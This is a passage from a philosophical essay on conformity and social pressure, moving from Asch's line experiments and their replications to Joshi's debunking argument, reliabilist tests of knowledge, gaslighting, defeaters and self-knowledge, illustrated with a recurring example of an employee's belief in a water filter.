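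Others saw the lines correctly but judged that the group must be right. One student who made ten errors said of his own choices, "Often mine still looked best, but I figured they were right." Another, who made eight, was "visually sure" that he was right but judged that he was certainly wrong. Students like these changed their minds about which line matched, although the lines looked the same to them as before. They usually knew they were giving the group's answer but didn't think it was false.

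Students who yielded at the level of action knew they were giving answers they didn't believe. They were afraid of looking odd or defective and wanted to blend into the group. One told Asch that it took more effort to agree with the others than to disagree. He had given way eight times but said it was three or four.

Asch asked 58 students how often they had gone against their own first choice to give the same answer as the others. Those who had never given way were almost all accurate, but nearly everyone else gave too low a number, and the 58 students underestimated by four on average. Poor memory doesn't explain this well, since it should have made some people guess too high. Students who were asked how often they had disagreed with the group were also much more accurate, underestimating by less than one on average. Asch thought most of the underestimates came from reluctance to admit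 something unpleasant.

That is probably right, but the wording of the question may explain some of the difference. A student who came to see the lines as the group did, or who became too confused to have a first choice, could honestly leave those rounds out. A low number might therefore come from a student who was hiding his conformity, had hidden it from himself, or had changed his mind.

A correct answer is not a reliable sign of what a student believed either. Some students became convinced that the majority was right but kept contradicting it because the experimenter had asked them to report what they saw. One of them gave way only once, yet said that he would call himself wrong in light of the others' opinions.

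Asch did not say how many students belonged to each type, but his other questions give some idea of how far the group affected their beliefs. Of 54 students, 70 per cent said that the others had made them doubt their own accuracy. He also asked 94 students whether, when they disagreed with the group, they had felt that a ruler would prove them right. Among those who never gave way, 87 per cent said yes, compared with only 41 per cent of those who gave way eight to eleven times. Many of the students who conformed most were therefore unsure of themselves even when they spoke up, which suggests that they were doing more than pretending when they gave way.

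Any effect on the students' beliefs was brief. After explaining the experiment, Asch showed the cards again to those who had made at least six errors, and they all chose the right lines. Some were astonished to hear what they had said 15 or 20 minutes earlier. But by then they knew that the majority had been acting, so this shows only that they could change back once they had no reason to trust the group.

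### Answering in private and answering for money

If people conform only to please an audience, they should stop when nobody can tell who gave which answer. When Deutsch and Gerard put students behind partitions, errors fell only a little, though some students had not realised they were anonymous.

People can also go along with a majority when they have little to gain from it. One student in Asch's experiment, who made ten errors, said he had voted for Dewey in a student ballot at election time although he preferred Truman, because he thought that most people preferred Dewey and that Dewey would win. A private answer is better evidence of belief than a public one, but some people go along with the majority in private too.

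Paying people to be right gives them a reason to say what they believe. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people on the University of Bern campus and analysed the results for 202. Each participant joined five confederates for ten rounds, and the confederates gave wrong answers in six. In those six rounds, participants gave the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time without payment, and 25 per cent of the time when each correct answer earned one Swiss franc.

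The money removed a quarter of the conformity, but more of it may have been insincere. A franc is a small reward for embarrassing yourself in front of five people, and a larger one might have had more effect. The payment also does not change the answer of someone who believes the group is right, because she expects to earn the franc by agreeing with it.

This may explain why earlier studies of paying people for correct answers, which Franzen and Mader review, seem to contradict one another. Baron and colleagues (1996) gave 90 people eyewitness tasks alongside two confederates who were always wrong. The chance of a $20 prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity, to 15 per cent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson (2020) showed 391 people the most popular answer to trivia questions online, and participants chose that answer more often when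 being right paid more.

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to stop pretending to agree with the group when they can see the answer for themselves, but a reason to rely on others more, perhaps sensibly, when they can't. Fujita and Mori (2017) found that individual rewards removed conformity in the line task, but the crucial condition had only ten people. Nora can't see lead in a glass of water, so her situation is closer to the hard tasks. If her firm paid her to be right about the filter, she might repeat the engineers' opinion more readily than she does now.

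### Seventy years of repetitions

Bond and Smith (1996) combined the results of 133 experiments that used Asch's line-judging task, with 4,627 participants from 17 countries, in *Culture and Conformity*. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that it tended to be higher in collectivist countries than in individualist ones, where people give less weight to the goals of their family or group.

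They measured conformity by subtracting the average number of errors people made without a group from the average number made with one, then dividing by the standard deviation (how widely scores vary) among those who faced a group. According to Save My Exams' *Two Key Studies of Cultural Dimensions*, a revision guide, the result was 0.90 for the United States, 0.56 for France and 2.48 for Fiji. Figures for single countries are rough, since 97 of the 133 experiments took place in the United States, which leaves an average of about two for each of the other countries.

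Presumably people in Fiji can judge the length of a line as well as people in France, so the difference in conformity between the countries is more likely to come from how people treat a disagreement than from what they see. Fijians may be more reluctant to contradict a group aloud, or they may be more willing to believe it. Bond and Smith follow the psychologist Serge Moscovici in thinking that majorities mostly produce compliance, in which people accept a view in public but keep their own in private. Asch's interviews suggest that this is true of only some people who conform.

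Perrin and Spencer failed to reproduce Asch's result with British students around 1980, and called his experiment a "child of its time". But other studies in Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal found levels of conformity comparable to his. Bond and Smith point out that the error rate in one of Asch's early studies had a margin of ten percentage points either way, so the results of even exact repetitions should differ a good deal.

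Recent replications have mostly succeeded. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the Bern experiment and a 2019 experiment from Bosnia and Herzegovina in which participants followed the majority 35.4 per cent of the time. *The Power of Social Influence: Evidence from the Lab and the Field*, a July 2025 conference paper, presents the Bern results again, along with a field experiment that also found conformity.

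The close match between the Bern and Asch results is less impressive than it looks, because a different choice of lines in Bern would have given a different average. Some lines were much harder to tell apart than others, and errors in single rounds of the unpaid experiment ranged from 10 to 47 per cent. Nobody in Bern judged the lines alone, so some of the errors on the harder ones may have been honest mistakes. The experiment does show that people still follow a unanimous group of strangers. FORRT's textbook chapter *Conformity* goes further and says it demonstrated that people conform "even when they know the answer is wrong", but Franzen and Mader recorded participants' answers, which don't establish whether participants knew they were wrong.

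### From lines to political opinions

Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The confederates answered first, and the experimenters varied at random which answers they gave. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said they shouldn't. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

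Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and note that it is close to the result for lines. But it compares people pushed one way with people pushed the other, and nobody answered alone. Someone who would agree with either group counts towards the 38 per cent, though only one of the groups would change the answer she would have given alone. If nobody deliberately defied the group, the confederates changed an average of about 19 answers in every 100. That is still a large effect for a few strangers who gave no arguments, though Franzen and Mader acknowledge that many participants may hardly have thought about the questions before.

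The participants gave these opinions aloud, and the experimenters did not ask them again in private. Franzen and Mader describe an older experiment in which participants answered anonymously. Richard Crutchfield (1955) asked people whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of the 40 people who answered individually, 19 per cent agreed, compared with 58 per cent of the 50 who thought that others had agreed. Anonymity made it less likely that they were trying to please the others, so their answers are better evidence of what they believed, but the groups were small.

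Discussion can have a large effect too. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) asked 58 people for their opinion on a local political issue. They asked again after some had discussed the issue in a group and others had read information against their view. Franzen and Mader report that 38 per cent changed their opinion after the discussion and 8 per cent after the reading. But people in a discussion hear reasons as well as feeling pressure, so some of the 38 per cent may have been persuaded by the reasons.

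Mallinson and Hatemi also cite a study by Levitan and Verhulst, who found that people changed their political attitudes after meeting a group that unanimously opposed them, and kept the new attitudes afterwards, although nobody had discussed the issue. Such persistence is some of the best evidence that a group can change beliefs, because people who were only pretending to agree could have stopped once the group had left.

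### What being left out does

The participants in these experiments risked little more than a moment's embarrassment. To study exclusion itself, psychologists often use Cyberball, a computer game in which a participant plays catch with two or more other players. She believes the other players are real people, but the computer controls them. In one condition they keep including her, and in the other they throw her the ball a few times at the start and then only to one another. Kipling Williams and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2000, found that excluded participants felt worse and were more likely to conform to other people's answers in a later task.

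That result suggests that people who have just lost one group's acceptance will try harder to win another's. It does not show whether they believe the new group or only want its approval.

Graeupner and Coman (2017) carried out two studies of whether exclusion makes people more inclined to believe in conspiracies. In the first, 119 people took part online (International Business Times). They wrote about a recent unpleasant interaction with friends and rated their feelings (*Conspiracy Theorists May Really Just Be Lonely*, Scientific American). Those who felt more excluded tended to believe more in conspiracies. Graeupner and Coman suggest that excluded people search for meaning in their lives and so begin to see patterns that aren't there. But people may also lose friends because they believe in conspiracies, and a study like this can't show which came first.

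The second study could test whether exclusion causes superstitious belief, because the researchers chose at random which students would feel excluded. Pacific Standard's *Social Exclusion Breeds Conspiratorial Thinking* reports that 102 Princeton students wrote short essays, supposedly so that two other people in the room could choose whom to work with. The researchers told some students that they had been chosen, told others that they had not, and told the rest nothing. The rejected students then scored higher on a test of superstitious beliefs.

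Princeton University's *Social Exclusion Leads to Conspiratorial Thinking, Study Finds* (2017) calls the research "solid experimental evidence" that people who feel excluded are more likely to hold conspiratorial beliefs. This overstates the findings, because the randomised experiment measured superstition and only the first study measured belief in conspiracies. The experiment was also too small, at about 34 students per group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of less than two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is a large effect to expect from a brief rejection by strangers.

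Belonging may also play a part in conspiracy beliefs. A study by Jan-Willem van Prooijen, reported by PsyPost, found that uncertainty about oneself together with a sense of belonging predicted such beliefs. This finding and the one about exclusion could both be true if exclusion makes people look for an explanation and belonging to a group gives them one.

In one respect, Graeupner and Coman's experiment is better evidence about belief than the line studies. The rejected students faced no group that wanted superstitious answers, so they had less reason to pretend. For the same reason, we can learn little from it about Nora, because her colleagues expect a particular opinion from her and she still has a place at lunch that she is afraid of losing. The experiment applies better to the two people who now eat alone.

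### Twenty minutes and twenty years

Asch's sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and most experiments since have also put students among people they didn't know. Friends might exert more pressure. Bond and Smith report that Williams and Sogon (1984) found much more conformity in Japan when the majority were friends than when they were strangers, but that Matsuda (1985) did not find the differences he expected between types of relationship.

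At one of the three colleges where Asch ran his experiment, the confederates were often friends or acquaintances of the student, who would have to face them again. Asch thought these students felt the conflict most deeply. Yet they gave way 33.4 per cent of the time, compared with 43 and 39.3 per cent at the other two colleges, though these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Their college had also taught them to value independence, which may have offset the extra pressure. Nearly all of Asch's students, including those who gave way most, said independence was better than conformity. People in a community that praises loyalty might not feel that they had given way.

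How far people give way depends on the task as much as on the group. In Asch's experiments, a student who doubted the group's answer about a line could look at the card again and see that the majority was wrong. Members of an echo chamber usually disagree with outsiders about things they can't check by looking, and the group has also taught them which sources to trust. A twenty-minute experiment with lines can't reproduce those conditions, so the experiments may greatly underestimate how far a community changes its members' beliefs. But they could also exaggerate the effect of pressure by itself, because Asch's students couldn't take time to think the disagreement over, consult anyone else or ask the others for their reasons, as people usually can in ordinary life.

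Studying long-standing members doesn't solve the problem, because people choose which groups to join and those who disagree may leave. If everyone who has worked at Nora's firm for ten years believes in the filter, the doubters may have found other jobs. Researchers would learn more by asking new employees in private what they think of the filter, in their first week and again a year later. They could then compare the answers with those of new employees at a similar firm where nobody loses friends over test results. They could also ask what each employee drinks at home, as another sign of whether they trust the filter.

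## Judging whether a belief shaped by pressure can be knowledge

A few of Asch's students seem to have believed what the group told them about the lines, if only for a few minutes. Nora may similarly have come to believe in the filter because people who believe in it have an easier time at work. The filter may well remove lead, but whether she knows this depends on how the pressure affected her belief and where her colleagues got their opinion.

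### How rewards can change a belief

In *Socially adaptive belief* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Williams argues that people sometimes form beliefs according to how they unconsciously expect others to react. Others often reward groundless beliefs and punish reasonable ones, so the belief that benefits someone most socially may not be the one her evidence supports. A belief is socially adaptive if a person holds it at least partly because of such rewards and penalties. It feels to her like a conclusion from the evidence, and she doesn't choose it to be popular.

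In *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), a post on a Cardiff University blog, Williams describes two kinds of belief that people lean towards. One kind is beliefs they would benefit from spreading, such as flattering ones about their own abilities or their side in a conflict. The other is beliefs that show others what they are like and where their loyalties lie. Nora's belief could be of either kind. Her firm does better if customers trust the filter, and trusting it herself shows her colleagues that she is one of them.

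The philosopher Eric Funkhouser defines a signal as something that design or selection has given the function of conveying information to a receiver in order to change what the receiver does. A peacock's tail, for example, is a signal to peahens. In *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, Funkhouser (2021) argues that beliefs can be signals too, because people are good at working out what others believe and treat them accordingly. The selection may be biological or cultural, or it may happen as one person learns which opinions others welcome. Only beliefs that people discuss and display are good candidates, which rules out Nora's belief about the quickest way home, since her colleagues would learn nothing about her loyalties from it.

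A strange belief can signal group membership better than a sensible one. The anthropologist John Tooby has pointed out that an honest person from any group might state a practical truth, but few people outside a group would affirm the particular miracle or conspiracy its members believe in.

Philosophers disagree about whether attitudes like these are really beliefs. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* contrasts George, a conspiracy theorist whose friends might call him disloyal if he admitted that Donald Trump was not currently running the US government, with Sally, who can change her mind about where her marble is without upsetting anyone. *Showing our seams*, a reply to Funkhouser, objects that he leaves out signals that are less than full beliefs and beliefs people use to signal to themselves. Funkhouser holds that the attitudes he describes are real beliefs because they affect how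 people vote and what they judge to be right. If George doesn't believe his theory, he can't know it, so the question of knowledge arises only for people who do believe.

### Why people don't just pretend

Nora could keep her place at lunch by praising the filter and hiding her doubts, but in *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents*, Joshi explains why this is hard. Her colleagues may be able to tell from her face or voice that she is insincere. She would have to notice who was in the room before she spoke and remember which opinion she had given to whom. If she thinks of herself as honest, she would also feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying one thing and believing another. She would avoid all of these problems if she came to believe what she was saying.

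People can't believe things at will. Joshi says most of us could not believe 2+2=5 even for a billion dollars. He thinks social rewards work indirectly, by influencing which evidence people look for, remember and question. The psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded from a large body of research that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to build a case that would persuade "a dispassionate observer". Someone who wants to defend the worse of two economic policies might remember that the better one could cause layoffs but overlook stronger evidence that the worse one would cause more.

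Joshi cites several experiments in support. In one, by Dan Kahan and colleagues, even people who were good with numbers made statistical mistakes when the data conflicted with their politics. Another found similar effects when people judged whether arguments were logically valid. These experiments suggest that people reason differently about conclusions they dislike, but not that social rewards cause the dislike. Someone who reached her political views on her own might also look harder for flaws in data that seemed wrong to her.

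The burden of pretending also varies. Some of Asch's students knowingly gave false answers, and Kuran thinks many citizens of communist Eastern Europe hid their opinions for years. So this burden helps explain why some people under pressure come to believe what they say, but we can't infer from the pressure alone that Nora is one of them.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth. It isn't enough that the believer might easily have believed something else. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi imagines that while waiting in a café for a late friend, you pick up a book and learn something about the economy of a medieval city. You would not have this belief if your friend had been on time, but if the book is reliable, there is nothing wrong with the belief.

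Joshi takes an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. You set out for Bermuda in a sailing boat from a random place, without a compass, and eventually reach land. You shouldn't be at all confident that it is Bermuda, because the wind was no more likely to take you there than anywhere else. Joshi thinks social rewards are like the wind. They push people towards whatever their group believes, and what the group believes depends on history, alliances and status. He concludes that if such rewards produced your belief, you are not fully justified in holding it and should be less confident.

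Here the rewards affect how Nora handles the evidence she has, whereas the argument about punished dissent concerned the evidence that other people keep from her. Joshi also thinks that a belief produced by social rewards is unjustified from the start, and that learning some psychology only helps you see this. By contrast, if a piece of paper looks red, you may be justified in believing that it is red until you learn that the room has a red light.

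Since biased reasoning feels like good reasoning, Joshi offers three outward signs that a belief may be socially adaptive: being wrong does the individual almost no harm, other people scrutinise the belief and reward or punish those who hold it, and the evidence is too complicated for anyone to check the claim easily. He compares these signs to the altitude at which pilots risk hypoxia, which a pilot can read on the altimeter even though she can't feel her judgement failing.

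Joshi uses the term "creedal beliefs" for beliefs that tend to show all three signs. They are the moral, political, religious or ideological assumptions that hold a community together, and he thinks it is very difficult to have knowledge about such matters.

### A climate opinion and a house

Joshi's main example is Susan, who thinks human-caused climate change is bunk. If her society gets its climate policy wrong, the results may be dire for her and everyone else. But her own mistake has almost no effect on the policy, and whatever harm it does is spread over billions of people. Suppose her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the wrong result would cost her $10,000. Her expected loss from voting the wrong way is a tenth of a cent, and losing one friend would be far worse for her. Her friends care what she thinks about the climate, and the subject is complicated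 enough for her to find arguments on either side.

The calculation changes if Susan cares about other people. If the wrong result would cost each of 100 million people $10,000, the expected loss from her vote is $100,000. Joshi says that even altruists gain little from being well informed about politics, but on these figures an altruist would have a strong reason to be right about the climate. His first condition therefore matters most for people whose reasoning responds mainly to what they could lose themselves.

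Now suppose Susan wants to buy a house by the sea. Her friends may like to hear her say that the sea isn't rising, but she will pay for the damage if the cellar floods. She can hire a surveyor, ask the neighbours about past floods and compare insurance quotes. Her friends are unlikely to drop her for deciding that a particular cellar is damp. None of Joshi's three conditions clearly holds, and he would expect her to be much more careful about the house than about climate policy.

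Nora's belief is somewhere in between. Her colleagues certainly scrutinise it. She can't see lead in water, though she could send a sample to a laboratory. She buys bottled water for her baby, so a mistake about the filter poses less risk to the person she most wants to protect. If the baby drank filtered water, Nora would have a powerful reason to find out whether the filter works.

Whether the conditions hold also depends on who matters to the believer. Joshi notes that a young professional in New York or Paris usually faces little social penalty for being an atheist, and in some circles might face more for being devout. In a community that ostracises unbelievers, the same person's religious belief would be much more suspect. Joshi says this argument doesn't apply to someone who enjoys contradicting his group, although he may have other bad reasons for what he believes.

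### Three tests of knowledge

A belief like Susan's may be only weak evidence that the claim she believes is true. Suppose the pressure on her is so strong that she would believe the claim with probability 0.90 if it were true and 0.85 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Someone who gave the claim a 50 per cent chance, and then learned only that Susan believes it, should raise that to about 51 per cent. If Susan had instead relied on good evidence, and would have believed the claim with probability 0.90 if it were true but only 0.10 if it were false, he should raise it to 90 per cent.

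Philosophers have proposed several tests that a true belief must pass to be knowledge. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman require that the process that produced the belief tends to produce true beliefs. Suppose Susan considers 100 true claims and 100 false ones under this kind of pressure. She will come to believe about 90 of the true ones and 85 of the false ones, so barely more than half of the beliefs she forms will be true.

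Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows a claim only if they would not believe it if it were false, a test now known as sensitivity. Susan fails this test too, since she would probably believe the claim even if it were false. Many philosophers think the test is too strict. If you were a brain in a vat, you would still believe that you weren't one, but it seems odd to say that you therefore don't know that you aren't one.

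The third test, safety, is whether the person could easily have been wrong. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that Oxford graduates like himself tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is, while Harvard graduates tended to reject it. If the distinction is sound, it could not easily have been unsound, so in one sense Cohen's belief is safe. But if he accepted it only because his teachers did, he could easily have gone to Harvard and rejected it. Defenders of safety usually say his belief fails the test, because following his teachers could easily have led him to a false belief.

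All three tests depend on what a belief is based on. The 51 per cent figure takes into account only that Susan believes the claim. If she has also seen good evidence for it, and that evidence would keep her believing it even if her friends stopped caring, the rewards need not prevent her from knowing it. Rewards are most damaging when they sustain a belief that the evidence could not sustain on its own.

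### When the group is right for good reasons

Suppose Leo accepts that people are changing the climate, mainly because his colleagues do and would be appalled if he didn't. His colleagues get their opinion from climate scientists and would change it if the scientists changed theirs. Suppose also that his colleagues are right about such questions 95 per cent of the time, and that pressure leads Leo to their answer 95 per cent of the time and to the opposite answer otherwise. His beliefs about them will then be true about 90 per cent of the time.

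Leo's belief about the climate can pass all three tests. It comes from a reliable process, he would probably not hold it if it were false, and he could not easily have been misled unless his colleagues could easily have trusted someone else. A reliabilist could say that he knows, even though he formed the belief because he wanted to be liked. Philosophers who think knowledge needs good grounds would ask whether Leo has them. He does if he also takes his colleagues' word as evidence of what scientists have found, but if he only wants their company, it is harder to say that he knows.

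Joshi's three conditions hold for Leo as well as Susan. He loses almost nothing if he is wrong, his colleagues scrutinise his opinion, and he can't easily check it. The conditions are therefore a reason to ask where a group's opinion comes from, and the answer may differ for two people under the same pressure.

In his book *Bad Beliefs*, Levy defends people like Leo, and often people like Susan, much as he defends members of echo chambers. As Joshi explains it, Levy thinks people who conform to those around them or defer to those with high status are using higher-order evidence. For example, if everyone around you believes it is three o'clock, you have a good reason to believe it without looking at a clock.

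Levy also argues that human societies depend on such deference. Native American communities that ate corn prepared it with an alkali. This releases niacin, which prevents the disease pellagra, but nobody discovered the chemistry until much later. When outsiders asked why, people usually said it was the custom. Anyone who had insisted on understanding the reason before following the custom could have become ill.

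Joshi replies that deference to custom and status has also helped sustain slavery, witch burning and foot-binding. Levy could answer that people who accepted these practices were responding reasonably to misleading evidence. Even if they were, they didn't know the practices were right. Showing that a belief is rational, or that we shouldn't blame the believer, doesn't show that it is knowledge.

The corn case also differs from Susan's opinion in a way that favours Joshi. Communities that prepared corn badly suffered for it, so there was some pressure to get the custom right. Joshi's first condition covers beliefs that lack this kind of correction, at least for the individual. There is more reason to trust a custom that survived because it kept people healthy than one that survived because people who questioned it lost their friends.

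We could separate Levy's explanation from Joshi's by asking what would happen if the rewards changed but the signs of competence stayed the same. Suppose Nora heard that her colleagues no longer cared what anyone thought of the filter. If she went on trusting the engineers because of their record, her belief would look like Levy's kind of deference. If her confidence faded over the next few weeks although she had learned nothing new about the engineers or the filter, her belief would seem to have depended on the lunches.

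### The reliable Oracle

Joshi considers another reply that a political partisan could make, which is that her own side may be like a highly reliable Oracle. Someone who is thoroughly biased in favour of such an Oracle and believes whatever it tells her will have mostly true beliefs. She may not understand much of what she believes, but her bias leads her to the truth.

Joshi's answer starts from the pattern behind Begby's "anti-peers", which is that American partisans who disagree about abortion tend to disagree about guns and immigration too. But the reasons that bear on one of these issues have little to do with the others. The partisan can treat her side as an Oracle only if she supposes that the other side is wrong about all of them.

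If two parties give opposite answers to every yes-or-no question, and one is right nine times in ten, the other must be right only one time in ten, which is far worse than guessing. A single mistaken assumption could lead a party to wrong answers on several connected questions, but it is harder to explain how a party could be so consistently wrong about unrelated ones.

A partisan might say that her party listens to experts, while the other defines itself by rejecting them. That would explain the other party's errors on unrelated subjects, but she would need some evidence for it from outside her own party. She could instead claim only that her party is right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40, which needs no special explanation. But if that is all she has to go on, her party's support for a claim should raise her confidence only from 50 to 60 per cent, which is too little for knowledge.

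Joshi adds that groups under pressure are unlikely to be as reliable as the Oracle, because their members keep awkward evidence to themselves. He also asks how the believer chose her Oracle. Suppose there are four Oracles, one of which is right 95 per cent of the time and the others half the time. Someone who picks one for its temple's architecture can expect to be right about 61 per cent of the time. If she happens to pick the good one, it is unclear whether to describe her method as "trusting this Oracle", which is reliable, or "trusting the Oracle with the nicest temple", which is not.

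Reliabilists have long struggled with how broadly to describe the way a belief was formed, which is called the generality problem. If we always chose the broader description, we might have to say that a child lucky enough to have truthful parents learns nothing from them. It seems better to ask what happens after the believer chooses whom to trust. If she would notice and stop listening when her Oracle began to get things wrong, the temple matters less. Partisans will find it hard to notice the Oracle's mistakes if their friends punish them for mentioning them.

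### Bad norms instead of bad believers

Williams and Joshi explain bad beliefs by what people gain from them. In *Bad social norms rather than bad believers*, Müller (2024) suggests instead that many people are only following their community's rules about how to form beliefs. These rules may cover which experts to trust, what counts as evidence, or when to think for yourself. "Do your own research!" is one of them, and even "Respect your elders!" can affect what people believe. A community needs shared rules because its members rely on what others have found out. When the rules are bad, people who follow them sincerely can end up with false beliefs.

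Müller offers an alternative reading of some research on politically motivated reasoning. Someone who ignores newspapers that contradict her party may be protecting her standing in it, or she may have learned that one doesn't look for evidence in those newspapers. He accepts that both can be true, since a group may find it easier to adopt a rule that protects its identity. He says that how much each contributes is an empirical question.

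Müller's theory may be difficult to test. He admits that finding bad beliefs on some topics but not others would count against it, because that would suggest that people care about those topics in particular. He answers that a community may have separate rules for separate topics. He may be right, but researchers would have to identify the rules beforehand. Otherwise, they could explain any pattern of belief by supposing a rule to match it.

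Müller mainly blames groups for bad norms. An individual often can't tell whether a norm is reliable, since she gets little clear feedback on the beliefs she forms by following it, and members of marginalised groups may have good reasons to distrust the institutions that could correct them. Some individuals are more to blame, particularly those who belong to several groups with conflicting norms and could have noticed the conflict. But a bad norm still isn't a source of knowledge, even for someone who is blameless for following it. If Nora's office has taught her that a one-page summary is all the evidence anyone needs, she may be blameless for believing in the filter and still not know that it works.

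### Whether the argument debunks too much

If all three of Joshi's conditions are easy to meet, his argument could threaten beliefs that nobody seriously doubts, such as one he discusses, that human beings built the Egyptian pyramids. People who say that aliens built them may suffer socially for it. Being wrong in itself seems to do a modern person no harm, and few of us could check who built them.

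Joshi gives three reasons why his argument does not threaten this belief. A person who got the pyramids so wrong would probably reason badly about other things, to her own harm. People react to talk of aliens with puzzlement and amusement, where they might react to a political heresy with anger. And the scholars who study the pyramids are under no comparable pressure to reach a particular conclusion. The last reason is the most convincing, but it is about the experts rather than the believer. It suggests adding to his three questions a fourth, about whether the people the believer relies on are themselves under pressure. For Leo, the answer depends on what happens to climate scientists who report a surprising result.

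Moral beliefs are harder to judge. Most people would be appalled to hear a friend defend slavery, someone who privately approved of it might not suffer for her mistake, and no instrument can measure whether slavery is wrong. Joshi doesn't want to debunk the belief that slavery is wrong. He suggests that people in earlier centuries already had enough evidence for it, and that social forces kept them from seeing this. But he leaves open how far his argument applies to widely shared moral beliefs, such as the belief that murder is wrong.

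The worry can also spread to beliefs that rewards have not affected. J. Adam Carter and Robin McKenna argue in *Skepticism Motivated* (2020) that politically motivated reasoning raises three sceptical challenges, and that these affect what intellectual humility requires. One reason doubt can spread is that people can't detect their own bias by looking inward. Suppose Nora based a political belief on good evidence, and that beliefs formed this way are 90 per cent likely to be true. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that her belief came from pressure of the kind Susan faced, she should be only about 75 per cent confident in it. She might then lack the justification she needs for knowledge, even though her reasoning was sound.

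### Losing trust in one's own judgement

Social pressure can also make a person lose knowledge. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. If people keep disbelieving someone, she may lose confidence in a particular belief, or in her ability to judge at all. Fricker recalls Simone de Beauvoir's story of an argument in which Jean-Paul Sartre took her ideas apart for hours and left her unsure what she thought, or even whether she could think.

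Gaslighting is a more deliberate attack on self-trust. The name comes from a Patrick Hamilton play that became a film in 1944. In the film, the gas lights in a couple's home dim whenever the husband secretly uses the lights in the attic. His wife notices, but he persuades her that she is imagining it. He also hides objects and convinces her that she lost them.

Suppose the wife starts at even odds that the lights are dimming, and what she sees favours that view by 19 to 1, which makes her 95 per cent confident. She trusts her husband, and his denial favours the opposite view by 9 to 1, so her confidence drops to about 68 per cent. If he then convinces her that what she sees is worthless as evidence, only his denial is left. Her confidence falls to 10 per cent, and she no longer believes what she used to know.

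Philosophers disagree about how far gaslighting is a matter of evidence. Kate Abramson, in *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting* (2014), treats it mainly as a moral wrong that works by manipulation. Andrew Spear replied in 2019 that it always has an epistemic side, because the victim is often trying to reason well about whom to believe. In the example, the wife applies the right rule to false information about herself. She is rather like Aisha, the pilot who had to consider whether hypoxia had spoiled her calculation, except that the wife's reason for self-doubt comes from someone who wants her to doubt herself.

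Even if the wife kept believing the lights were dimming, her doubts about her eyes might defeat her justification. Those who think Aisha should still trust her correct calculation may say the wife still knows. Others will say she can't know something while she has good reason to think she is unable to judge it. In the film, her confidence returns when a detective visits and sees the lights dim too.

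The two colleagues who asked for the full results could lose knowledge in this way. If everyone treats their question as a sign that they don't understand laboratory work, they may begin to wonder whether they ever saw anything odd in the summary. Fricker's main cases involve prejudice against a person's social identity, which may play no part here, but the effect on the colleagues' confidence could be the same. Nora would then have lost two possible critics, since they might have stopped doubting the summary rather than just hiding their doubts from her.

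### Evidence a person should have had

A believer may also avoid the evidence that would have corrected her. Suppose the filter does remove lead, but a faulty instrument once produced a bad result. A memo reporting that result has sat unopened in Nora's inbox for a month because she suspects it will only cause trouble. A later memo, also unopened, explains that the instrument was faulty. Nora has no doubts about the filter, and her belief is true.

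Epistemologists such as Jennifer Lackey would ask whether Nora has a normative defeater. A psychological defeater is a doubt that a person has, while a normative defeater is one that she ought to have, given the evidence available to her. Simion's doctor, who has stopped reading the journals, has a normative defeater. If Nora had a duty to read the memo, perhaps because she approves the money for testing, her failure to read it may count against her justification much as reading it would have.

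Evidentialists such as Richard Feldman think that what a person is justified in believing depends on the evidence she has now. On this view, Nora may have been wrong not to open the memo, but her belief still fits her evidence. The two sides are partly assessing different things, since Feldman's view covers what Nora should believe now if she can't get to her inbox, but not whether she handled the question well. Still, if she can improve her position by avoiding memos, it seems a theory of justification should account for that.

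Some philosophers think that evidence against a person's belief can stop it from being knowledge just because other people around her have that evidence. Gilbert Harman imagined a woman who reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. To prevent unrest, the leader's associates go on television and deny it. Nearly everyone else has heard the denials and doesn't know what to believe, but she missed them. Harman thought she doesn't know about the assassination, even though she believes a reliable report and has done nothing wrong.

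B. J. C. Madison argues in *On Social Defeat* that cases like this give us no reason to recognise a special kind of social defeater. That seems right about Nora. Not opening the memo counts against her because she could have opened it and had reason to, and this would be true even if nobody else in the office had read it. The number of colleagues who have read it matters only indirectly, because the more there are, the harder she must work to avoid hearing about it.

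If Nora opened only the first memo, she would have a good reason to doubt the filter. If she then opened the second, she would have good grounds for trusting it again, and her trust would no longer depend on her having avoided the evidence.

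## Finding out what you believe when a group is watching

Nora praises the filter at work but buys bottled water for the baby. So she might wonder whether she believes in the filter at all before she asks whether her belief amounts to knowledge. The obvious way to find out is to ask herself, and philosophers have an account of why that usually works.

### Looking at the world to learn your own mind

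In 1982 Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the same things you would if they had asked whether there will be one, rather than searching your mind for a belief. In general, the transparency method is to find out whether you believe a claim by considering whether it is true. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, points out that you could instead answer by remembering that you told a friend this morning that you feared a war. But most philosophers accept that the method generally works.

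Alex Byrne proposed a rule for finding out what you believe: if p, believe that you believe that p. Suppose Nora sees drops on the window and concludes that it is raining. Following the rule, she also concludes that she believes it is raining. She is right about her belief even if the drops came from a neighbour's hose, because she has just formed it. The rule works only for her own beliefs, since seeing rain gives her very little evidence about whether a colleague in a windowless room thinks it is raining.

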